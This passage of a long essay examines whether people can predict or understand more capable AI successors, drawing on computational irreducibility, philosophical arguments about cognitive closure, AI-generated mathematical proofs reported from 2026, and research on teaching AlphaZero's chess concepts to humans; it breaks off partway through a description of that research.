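Some processes are hard to predict even though their rules are short, fully known and unaffected by anyone's forecasts. A simple kind of cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under one such rule, a single black cell grows into a block that gains a black cell at each end every step. The *n*th row has 2*n* − 1 black cells, so anyone can calculate that the millionth row has 1,999,999 without drawing the others.

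Other rules produce rows that look random. The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complex automata are computationally irreducible, which means the only way to find the millionth row is to work through the rows before it.

*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) makes this idea exact. It defines a process as irreducible if every program that can calculate any chosen stage must first produce something close to each earlier stage. "Close" means that another program can quickly recover the earlier stage from what the first program has written down.

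They then proved that no program can beat a step-by-step simulation of such a process by more than a constant factor. A faster program would still pass close to every stage, so we could add a routine that recovers and writes out each one. This would take little extra time and turn the program into a full step-by-step simulation, so the original can't be much faster than the best simulation.

Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process fits their definition. Their candidates included the automaton rule 30, the prime numbers and even the powers of 2 written in decimal. We can therefore reasonably suspect that the thinking of an advanced mind has no shortcut, but we cannot yet infer this from the theorem.

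An irreducible process may still be predictable in outline. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld studied the 256 simplest automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and looked for a rule that the blocks followed exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256. In rule 146, for example, the cells look random. But if you group them in threes and mark a block only when all three cells are black, the marked blocks follow a very simple rule and die out predictably.

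The predictable features may not be interesting. Israeli and Goldenfeld were sure of irreducibility only for rule 110, which can carry out any computation. (Zwirn and Delahaye's stricter definition leaves even this case open.) The simple forecast they found for rule 110 is that one particular pattern of five cells will never appear after the start. They found no rule at all for 16 automata, including rule 30. Some facts about a successor might likewise be easy to predict but useless.

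### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has tried to turn Vingean unpredictability into a formal result. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy defines it as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
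2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person following its program by hand at one position a second would need more than six years to repeat one second of its search, and over 1,100 years to work out a move that took Deep Blue three minutes. By the end, the person would have arrived at exactly the same move without getting any better at chess.

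Yampolskiy could fairly reply that an answer 1,100 years late is not a prediction. The proof then needs a time limit, but even that isn't quite enough, because you could run a copy of Deep Blue on a faster computer and read its move before the original had made it. That would predict the move even if you didn't know the rules of chess. You and the computer together would play as well as Deep Blue, so the chess argument holds for the pair of you, but it doesn't show that you are as smart as Deep Blue.

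People could use this method on a successor only if they had an exact copy of it, everything the original was going to see, and a faster computer. Successors that did most of the world's thinking would probably run on most of the world's best computers. The method is more useful early on, while developers still hold the copies and can run them in isolation.

The proof can be repaired by narrowing its conclusion to say that no person without such help can predict every decision of a superintelligence in time, which is true almost by definition. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance, and he quotes opponents, including Bostrom, who expect much about the distant future to be predictable. His rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence also has exceptions, since noughts and crosses offers no surprises however large the gap.

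He goes further and concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because you can know that a machine won't do a certain thing without knowing what it will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about another impossibility result, by Alfonseca and colleagues. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is safe, because such an algorithm could also decide whether any program ever stops running, which Turing showed to be impossible. But by the same reasoning, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it works as a calculator, and engineers still build reliable calculators because they only have to understand the ones they build.

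Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that intelligence is different. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple method could predict whether the system would do harm, the system could apply that method to itself and know the result before deliberating, so they conclude that no such method exists.

This works only if the method is simple enough for the system to use. An outsider with much more computing power might predict someone's choice from detailed knowledge of their brain. People also know some results of their deliberations in advance. While you are deciding what to cook tonight, you can be quite sure you won't decide to poison your guests. A safety forecast might need only this kind of confidence, although it is harder to justify for a mind whose values we don't know.

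### Partial forecasts and later explanations

A less capable system can often predict a more capable one better than chance. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* describes a program, vastly simpler than a human brain, that asked people to press either of two keys in any order they liked. It looked for patterns in their earlier choices and guessed the next key correctly about 70% of the time.

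How useful it is to predict most of a more capable mind's moves depends on how much the mistakes matter. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves with 90% accuracy, and your errors were independent, you would have a 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, chance of predicting 40 in a row. You would probably also miss the moves that decided the game, because a weaker player finds those hardest to see. If a successor did what people expected 99.9% of the time but made a million decisions a day, it would still surprise them a thousand times a day, which might be harmless in a warehouse but disastrous in an army.

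Average performance can be much easier to predict than particular abilities. Some years ago, Anthropic reported that developers of large language models could forecast a model's overall error on a broad range of text before training it, but not which specific abilities it would have or what it would produce for a given user. A government that knew how fast artificial minds were improving might still not know what they would be able to do a year later.

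Even if these arguments are right, people may still be able to understand a move after they have seen it. A student can follow a proof she would never have found. After a chess game, a weaker player can try out the alternatives and see why they lose, and researchers have taught grandmasters some of the ideas behind a chess program's play. But this takes time, and the move may already have done damage. Some ideas might also remain beyond us, however patiently a successor explained them.

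People can't list a more capable mind's exact moves in advance, at least without a copy of it and a faster computer. They may still be able to forecast the general result and make sense of the moves later. Nobody in the eleventh century could have predicted the air conditioner, though anyone could have foreseen that people would keep looking for ways to cool their houses. A patient teacher could probably have explained to them in an afternoon how an air conditioner works.

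## Whether some thoughts are beyond human understanding in principle

A patient teacher could have explained the air conditioner because the pupils had minds like ours and lacked only the physics. A dog can learn to sit, but no amount of teaching will get it to understand why the room is cool. Some of our successors' thoughts might be beyond our understanding in the same way.

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind could surpass ours. Weak superhumanity means a human-like mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity means something more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those years in less than nine hours, but it would presumably still learn only the kinds of things dogs can learn.

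With enough time, a person could follow a weakly superhuman mind's notes, since they contain nothing a person couldn't have thought, but more time might not help a person follow the notes of a strongly superhuman mind.

A dog's mind would not become a human mind however much it was sped up, so speed can't turn every kind of mind into every other kind. This doesn't show that people face a similar limit, because human thinking may have crossed a threshold that dogs never reached, after which no thought is beyond understanding. Much of the disagreement is about whether such a threshold exists.

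### The case for closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if the ways it forms concepts can't lead it to grasp that property or theory. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. Closure to a problem is relative if some other possible mind could solve it, and absolute if none could.

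Successors would have an advantage over us only under relative closure, where some thoughts are beyond human minds but not beyond theirs. A limit on every mind, such as the one that rules out Laplace's demon, applies to them as much as to us.

A mind that cannot grasp an explanation may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn describes a creature whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived, as the philosopher David Hume believed ours are. It might notice that a gas presses harder on its container when heated and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it could never form the idea of an atom.

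McGinn thinks people are in this position over consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience.
2. We could look for this property by introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection reveals our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Our senses present the brain as an object in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain experience.
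5. Scientists form new concepts by extending what they perceive, as when they thought of molecules as very small objects, or by asking what would explain it. Neither method leads to the missing property, because physical properties are enough to explain physical observations.
6. The property is therefore closed to us.

The fifth step is the weakest. McGinn says that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. He also allows that a mind that thought about brains the way we think about numbers might solve the problem easily. Physicists already describe atoms with mathematical objects that resemble nothing anyone has seen, so such a mind may be less foreign to us than he thinks.

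Even if McGinn is right, most successors would have no advantage over us in solving his example problem. He says our descendants would still fail to solve it, however large their frontal lobes became, as long as they formed concepts as we do. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than the original brain would fail too. To do better, a successor would need a new way of forming concepts, which more intelligence of the present kind wouldn't provide.

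Jerry Fodor and Noam Chomsky argued for closure from the nature of minds in general. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's argument in four steps:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. A built-in structure limits what a mind can believe.
3. A mind with such limits is closed to some important truths.
4. Human minds are therefore closed to some important truths.

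Chomsky's version draws on his theory of language. He holds that children can learn a language from little evidence because they have an inborn grammar, which suits human languages and rules out others. In his view people also have an inborn "science-forming faculty", which allows them to reach some theories but not others. He uses "problems" for questions we could in principle answer and "mysteries" for the rest. Neither he nor Fodor claims to know exactly which questions are mysteries.

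Thomas Nagel argues in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be things humans can never conceive of. His analogy, as Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, is with people who never develop past the mental age of nine. We can conceive of things that they never will, and beings as far above us as we are above them might conceive of things that we never will. If everyone on a planet had a mental age of nine, the theory of relativity would still be true. A philosopher there who suspected that some truths were beyond her kind would be right, even though she couldn't give an example.

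Nagel was answering philosophers who hold that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. Edward complains that Nagel explains why the opposite view is natural but doesn't address his opponents' reasons. The complaint is fair, but Nagel's case still makes cognitive closure easy to understand, and it avoids the gap between species that makes comparisons with dogs suspect. It shows that the existence of truths beyond us wouldn't be strange, though it doesn't show that there are any.

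### Whether asking a question puts its answer within reach

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel think the comparison with animals fails because people can ask questions that a dog can't, such as why the room is cool, and anyone who understands a question should be able to understand its answer. Dennett imagines a library that contains every possible book. One of them must be the best statement of the solution to the problem of free will in fewer than 500 pages of short English sentences. We could understand every sentence in that book, so he sees no reason why we couldn't understand the solution.

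But the library must also contain the best one-page description of the human genome, which leaves nearly everything out. Similarly, the best book of under 500 pages might still be bad.

Understanding every sentence of an explanation may not be enough to understand the explanation either. In Edward's example, a child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns. The players explain, demonstrating on the board, that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child can't follow, and tests show that she will never be able to follow such explanations except in simple positions. She understands the question and has every concept the answer requires, such as king and move, but she can't understand the answer.

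Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, defends the comparison with animals by arguing that some limits on what animals can understand don't depend on whether they can understand questions. He also points out that asking a question requires little knowledge of its subject. Someone who asks "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space-time'?" has asked about space-time, even if they know nothing else about it. Being able to ask about everything is therefore weak evidence of being able to understand everything.

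### Deutsch's universality argument

The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), rejects the fear that artificial minds might think so well that people would be like insects to them. His argument is short:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other computer.
3. Human brains have such a set. (Deutsch leaves this step unstated.)
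4. Human brains can therefore think anything that an artificial mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory.
5. Technology can remove both differences.

Computer scientists accept the second step, provided the computer has enough memory. The third is also plausible, because anyone who can follow simple rules with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computation. But many of Nagel's nine-year-olds could do this too, and so can Rule 110, the row of black and white cells. Neither can understand relativity, so being able to carry out any computation isn't enough to understand everything.

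The doubtful step is the fourth, which moves from carrying out a computation to thinking the thought. In John Searle's best-known thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think they are writing to a fluent speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Some philosophers reply that the man, the rulebook and his notes together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the man doesn't. A person who worked through Deep Blue's program by hand would get no better at chess, and someone who worked through a successor's thoughts the same way might complete the whole computation without having any of the thoughts.

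Edward's child might get further with a pencil. If the losing player has three possible replies at each turn, a checkmate in four moves branches into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 lines of play. The child can play through each line, tick it off when it ends in checkmate, and know that the win was forced. She can also show you how to answer any defence. But she only partly understands the win, even though she has done the whole computation, because she doesn't see what the 27 lines have in common and so won't notice the same idea in her next game.

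Deutsch also argues, following Popper, that all thinking beings must create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and criticising their guesses. If a successor's ideas came from a process that we share, we might learn them as we learn other people's. But beings that share a process need not be able to reach the same results. People with a mental age of nine also make guesses and criticise them, yet they can't understand everything that other adults can.

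Deutsch could reply that people lack only memory and speed, and that technology could supply both. This may be true, but the chess example suggests that a notebook wouldn't be enough and someone would have to alter the brain itself. Edward notes that Nagel wouldn't count a person who improved that much as one of "us". Deutsch and Nagel could therefore agree about everything that would happen and still disagree about whether human beings had understood the successor.

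### Thoughts that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson argued against the idea of a wholly alien way of thinking. Philosophers often call a system of categories that organises experience a conceptual scheme. Davidson associated schemes with languages, so a completely different scheme would be a language that was "largely true but not translatable". He thought this made no sense, because we don't understand truth apart from translation.

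He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, whose account of truth requires a statement like this for every sentence of a language:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German. If we could never translate anything a creature uttered, we would have no grounds for calling its utterances true, or even calling them speech. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, nobody could be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from their own.

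If a group of machines exchanged signals nobody could read, and a bridge then went up, it would be natural to say that the machines were talking. Davidson could reply that if engineers had noticed which signals came before deliveries of steel, they had begun to translate. He would be right, but the engineers might never manage to translate anything except the orders for steel.

Davidson also denied that we could make sense of a partial failure of translation. He argued that to interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. When one of their sentences makes no sense to us, we can't sharply distinguish a foreign concept from a strange opinion. This is a good reason not to claim that machines have concepts we lack, but a weaker reason to think that they don't, because the marks in a book are sentences even though a dog can't tell that they are.

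Edward shows that incomprehensible successors are possible even if Davidson is right. Davidson's argument rules out thoughts that no one could put into our language, but it doesn't guarantee that we would understand the translation. The chess players explained the checkmate in the child's own language, and she still couldn't follow. A successor might likewise translate all its thoughts into grammatical English, and we still might not understand them.

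### Stating a theory and grasping it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) say that McGinn confuses representational and psychological closure. A mind is representationally closed to something if it cannot, in principle, produce the true theory of it, and psychologically closed if it cannot, in principle, grasp that theory intuitively, even when it is stated correctly.

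*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives a good example of the difference: the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. You can make a cube from two squares by joining their matching corners. The squares have 8 corners and 8 edges between them, and joining the corners adds 4 edges, for a total of 12. You can make a tesseract from two cubes in the same way. The cubes have 16 corners and 24 edges between them, and joining the corners adds 8 edges, for a total of 32. You now know how many corners and edges a tesseract has, although you almost certainly can't picture one.

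Vlerick and Boudry list four combinations:

| | People can grasp a theory of the subject | People can't grasp the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state the true theory** | Ordinary successful science | Possibly quantum mechanics |
| **People can't state the true theory** | A false theory makes sense to them | The true theory would baffle them even if someone handed it to them |

A false theory can make perfect sense, as Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy did. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in two places at once. Few people can grasp this intuitively, but physicists can still use the equations to make very accurate predictions.

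Vlerick and Boudry say that McGinn overlooks the quantum mechanics case. He describes how our heads spin when we think about consciousness, then concludes that we can never have the true theory of it. Their criticism is fair to the passages they quote from his later work, but less fair to his 1989 argument, which is partly about how scientists form concepts and so bears on whether they could state the theory.

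The list also leaves out a case that could be important with successors. There might be theories that people could never discover on their own but could understand once somebody explained them. If successors discovered and explained such theories, they could become a normal part of education.

If successors gave us a true theory that we couldn't grasp, we would still be much better off than a dog, because we could use its equations as long as we had some way to check them. We already use the theory of curved space-time this way in satellite navigation, although nobody can visualise curved space-time as easily as a falling apple.

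Psychological closure may also be less permanent than it looks. The ideas that the Earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed absurd. Boudry and colleagues describe how physics students begin by trusting the mathematics of quantum mechanics and slowly develop a feel for it, often by comparing quantum states with ordinary waves. An expert can often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect the limits of understanding to resemble a swamp rather than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last.

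### What tools and notation can do

Vlerick rejects the third step of Fodor's argument, which infers from limits on how we think that there are truths we can't reach. Two creatures might each need to locate a point on a map one kilometre square. One uses a pair of coordinates. The other can't think in coordinates, so it divides the map into quarters, picks the quarter containing the point, and divides that again. After ten rounds, it has narrowed the location to a square about a metre wide, and it can continue for as long as it likes. It can therefore locate the point even though it can't represent it the way the first creature does.

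Limits on thinking don't always put truths out of reach, but sometimes they do. A creature that could count only "one, two, many" would have no way to tell 17 from 18. Vlerick accepts that some things might be beyond our understanding, but denies that Fodor has proved it.

Vlerick also thinks that Fodor, Chomsky and McGinn were wrong to consider only the unaided mind. McGinn compares thinking to movement. People walk well, swim with difficulty and shouldn't try to fly. Vlerick answers that people do fly, in aeroplanes, and that writing, mathematics, instruments and other people extend the mind in a similar way. Kant held that the human mind could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, but Einstein used mathematics to conceive of them differently.

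Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reasoned that human brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds, so humans would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though our brains have hardly changed since. Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who calls a problem permanently closed must show that no possible combination of tools will ever help, including tools nobody has invented yet.

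This is a reasonable demand to make of McGinn, who names a particular problem and says we will never solve it. But the history of science can't show that humans can understand everything, because it records only what people managed to understand. A truth beyond human understanding would appear in it, at most, as an unanswered question, and we couldn't tell that question from one that will be answered in fifty years.

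In an essay on what we can know about things we can't even imagine, the computer scientist David Wolpert (2022) asks whether our tools for understanding are themselves limited. His reasons for doubt are that intelligence takes a lot of resources, so natural selection would not have favored much more of it than we needed, that every other species seems to have limits, and that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. In an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, he writes that he suspects his dog can't imagine that people made its metal food can from rocks, or that machines make the white lines in the sky.

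Language helps people get past the limits of their brains, but Wolpert thinks language is severely limited too. People ultimately formulate mathematics in human language, so mathematics may have the same limits. If so, Vlerick's tools might greatly extend what we can understand and still leave some things we can't.

Wolpert's argument about the resources intelligence requires proves little on its own, since our ancestors didn't need quantum mechanics either. The comparison with other species is more suggestive, but no other species writes, and writing may explain the difference. His worry about mathematics is harder to dismiss but also harder to test, because we can't compare our mathematics with a kind we can't write. He offers only a "partial, sort-of, sideways answer", and suggests that people might escape their limits by meeting aliens or by building a computer to investigate what its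 makers can't comprehend. On that view, people may have to build a successor to find out whether anything is beyond their understanding.

### Who counts as "us"

Roden argues against the possibility of a radical alien, a being that humans could never understand even in principle. He reasons that if such a being existed, being unable to understand it would be a necessary part of being human. Because he rejects the idea of a human essence, he concludes that there is no fixed set of things that humans can't interpret, and so no reason to think that posthumans would belong to one.

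He accepts that people might still try to understand posthumans and fail. Posthuman thinking could be so powerful or so strangely formatted that only people with similar alterations could follow it. But the technology that created such minds might also create go-betweens who could think in both formats, and "Posthuman Studies" might become a real subject. (A go-between might understand a posthuman thought and still be unable to explain it to the rest of us, as a physicist might fail to explain relativity to one of Nagel's nine-year-olds.)

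Roden's argument works against claims about humanity as such, but McGinn's definition is about types of mind, and we can describe a type without assuming that anyone must belong to it forever. Illiterate people can't read a letter, although they could learn to. Similarly, some thoughts might be closed to every unaltered human brain, even though people could alter their brains.

Roden therefore gives us a reason to ask how much a person would have to change to understand a successor. A successor that people could understand after a few years of study would hardly be alien, but many people would choose not to understand one if doing so required replacing half their brain.

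### Limits of time, memory and lifespan

Many thoughts could be out of our reach in practice even if none is beyond human understanding in principle. An explanation could consist entirely of easy steps and still be too long to check in a lifetime, even for a reader who checked one step a second for eight hours a day, every day of the year.

| Steps in the explanation | Time for one reader |
|---|---|
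| 1 million | 35 days |
| 1 billion | 95 years |
| 1 trillion | 95,000 years |

An ordinary reader could understand each step of the billion-step explanation, but she wouldn't live long enough to finish it. She would have trouble remembering it even sooner, because a step might depend on something she read sixty years earlier.

A hundred thousand readers could divide the billion steps among themselves and finish in under three hours. They would then have good reason to believe the conclusion, though none of them would have followed more than a tiny part of the argument. Boudry and colleagues would call this collective understanding. They think the discovery of the Higgs boson is an example, since probably no single scientist understands all the details. Collective understanding is a real achievement, but it isn't clear that any of the hundred thousand readers could explain why the conclusion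 was true.

Longer lives, better notes and faster brains would all help with practical limits on understanding. A thought is beyond a mind in principle if that mind, unaltered, could not understand it even with unlimited time and paper. In Vinge's example, a dog's mind running at very high speed would still not gain human insight.

The arguments that some thoughts are beyond human understanding in principle establish less than they seem to. Nagel's example of nine-year-olds shows that the idea makes sense, and Fodor and Chomsky give reasons to think it possible. McGinn would have found a real example if he were right about how people form concepts, but he probably isn't. Against this, Deutsch shows that people could carry out any computation a successor can, given enough time and memory. This means we could get the successor's answers, but not that we could understand them. Davidson and Roden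 rule out only the most extreme kinds of alien.

The practical limits are much more certain, and they arise even with weak superhumanity. A mind that read a million times faster than our reader would finish the billion-step explanation in 17 minutes.

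## What today's AI-written proofs and machine concepts show about understanding

In 2026 AI systems began to produce work that nobody fully understood when it appeared, so people can now test some of the arguments about incomprehensible successors against real cases. The clearest cases are mathematical proofs. People may fail to understand a proof because nobody has read it yet, because it is too long to read given the limits of human time and memory, or because it uses concepts they don't have. Only the third reason would suggest that some thoughts are beyond us in principle, and only if we couldn't learn those concepts.

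### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only on one straight line, apart from some zeros that mathematicians already understood. If he was right, a formula for the number of primes below any given number has only a very small error. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved Riemann's hypothesis.

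Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument, rather than as an ordinary paper. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified the proof a day later. They ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

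People knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before anyone could fully explain why. Alpöge chose the approach, but Claude supplied key steps, and he warned that his own summary of them "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understood the proof yet.

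At ten seconds a line, someone reading 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would need about 24 years to read 17 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions, according to Techno-Science's *Hypothèse de Riemann* (2026). They designed one, of about 300,000 lines, to be readable and the other, of about 76,000, to be compact. The compact version would take about five weeks to read at the same pace.

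| Computer-checked proof | Lines of Lean | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, as first released | 17,000,000 | 24 years |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13,000,000 | 18 years |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | 616,000 | 43 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis, readable version | 300,000 | 21 weeks |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact version | 76,000 | 5 weeks |

A proof can be long without being deep. Mathematicians have understood a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s, yet Claude's computer-checkable version took 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Alpöge admitted that his Riemann code was "full of garbage", according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He also said that his claim of a 250,000-page written version, which several news outlets had repeated, was a joke.

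Reading a line is also much easier than understanding it. Siniša Slijepčević led a team in Zagreb that used AI to turn the code into ordinary mathematical prose. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, he says a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, but would probably need several years. Three years of full-time work would be nearly five minutes per line of the compact version.

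### How people began to understand it

At least ten accounts of the main ideas appeared within 24 hours of the announcement, but Slijepčević estimates that they covered only the top 15 to 20% of the proof. A very complicated construction called the theta tower lay beneath that part. Several dozen AI agents spent four days working through it, and mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost.

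Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large. These two demands can conflict. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be 0.

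On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. As MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains, she defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. She proves that if an average of these samples stays below a certain limit, the Riemann hypothesis is true, because a zero off Riemann's line would make the sum swing widely enough to push the average above that limit.

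Holtz's note explains why showing that the average stays below the ceiling would be enough to prove the hypothesis, but not why the average stays below it. Proving that is the hardest part, and readers still have to go to the long proof for it.

At first, nobody had read the Riemann proof, and in its original form it was too long for most people ever to read. Still, it gives little support to the idea that machines use concepts we can't understand. Slijepčević's team found that some key steps relied on results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, although the code never mentioned them. The way Claude combined such results may be new, but people are already learning it.

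### Unread and unreadable proofs

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, was a simpler case. The company announced on 8 September 2026 that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, reports that some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. The proof consists of a 166-page text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and when Gamburd wrote his essay soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. A person could still read the text, since a mathematician who spent a working day on each page would finish in about eight months.

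A proof made with AI help can still be easy to explain. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used AI in their own work on the same problem, and Buckmaster explained the main ideas to Terence Tao in half an hour on the phone.

Gamburd expects AI systems to produce truly unreadable proofs before long, because developers reward a system when the checker accepts its proof, whether or not people can read it. The first version of the Riemann proof fits this prediction. But the checker also makes it safe to tidy up a proof afterwards, because it can confirm after every change that the proof still works. Anthropic's staff and Claude cut the Riemann proof by 99.6% in five days. It is less clear that anyone would pay for the same work on a little-known theorem.

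Several other AI results of 2026 turned out to be fairly easy for experts to absorb:

- In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, notes that nine mathematicians published a paper explaining the argument the same day. They had to discuss, simplify and improve it first.
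- In August Alpöge and a colleague used Claude to show that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on Riemann's line. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then found a new proof based on older human papers, and asks whether someone could have combined their methods 26 years earlier.
- In October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast a computer can solve a certain logic problem. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

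These proofs were much harder to find than to follow. They support Vingean unpredictability, since nobody knew what the machines would come up with, but they are also evidence that people can understand a surprising result after seeing it.

The best examples of unreadable proofs are older and did not involve language models. *Truth Without Comprehension* (Yu and Jia, 2025) describes the 2016 solution to a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². The problem asks whether you can colour every whole number red or blue without making all three numbers in any triple the same colour. A computer search showed that you can't, even if you colour only the numbers up to 7,825.

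The record of that search fills about 200 terabytes. If each line were 50 characters long and took ten seconds to read, reading it all would take one person more than five million working years. A computing cluster can check the whole record in about two days. A later proof about a quantity called the fifth Schur number produced a record ten times as large.

A bright child could understand the question about colours, and each step of the search is simple, but nobody has an explanation much shorter than the search. This is strong evidence for a practical limit on understanding, one that can arise even when no mind with concepts beyond our own is involved.

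Yu and Jia suspected that AI-written proofs would also resist shortening. They point out that some true statements can be proved to have no much shorter proof within a given formal system. The Riemann proof was shortened rapidly, which counts against their suspicion, at least as a general rule, but some important theorem may still have only enormous proofs. Yu and Jia accept that mathematics might then split into a part people can understand and a part they can't.

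### Whether AI provers have invented concepts

A problem that would otherwise take endless searching can become easy with the right concept. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) gives the example of trying to cover a chessboard with dominoes when two diagonally opposite corners are missing. Trying one arrangement after another teaches you almost nothing. But if you colour the squares alternately black and white, the missing corners are the same colour, so the remaining 62 squares are split into 32 of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so dominoes can't cover the whole board.

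Asvin G. calls an idea like colouring an explicit concept, because it gives the solver a new kind of move. An implicit concept, such as a chess player's sense that a position is dangerous, only helps the solver choose among existing moves. Before the results of autumn 2026, Asvin G. argued that AI systems could not yet create an explicit concept while working on a single problem.

The theta tower may be a counterexample. Theta lifts already existed, but the proof chains them together in a way that seems new, and Slijepčević thinks the most valuable ideas are there. Whether this counts as a new concept or a very long combination of old ones depends on how useful it proves elsewhere. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, has proposed a similar test, which Gamburd quotes. He wants to see proofs whose methods are new and surprising but "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural".

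A machine could pass Gowers's test only by producing something people understand, so passing it would show that the machine was creative, not that its ideas were beyond human understanding. The mathematician Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that bears more directly on alien concepts. He would give an AI system only the statement of a hard conjecture, with no other human mathematics, and ask whether the conjecture is true. Sarnak expects the system to fail. If it succeeded, he says, people would know that important statements were true without knowing why.

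None of the proofs of 2026 came from a test like this, because the systems had already learned from human mathematics. We should therefore expect these systems to think largely in human concepts. A machine that learned a subject without any human examples would be a better place to look for non-human concepts.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess that way. It knew only the rules and improved by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero used and strong human players didn't. They worked in three steps:

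1. AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a worse line. They then calculated a weighted combination of the numbers that separated the two, and treated it as a candidate concept.
2. They kept the candidates that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than the games of strong human players.
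3. They chose positions in which a concept was prominent and used them to train a weaker version of AlphaZero. If it got better at other positions that involved the concept, they counted the concept as teachable.

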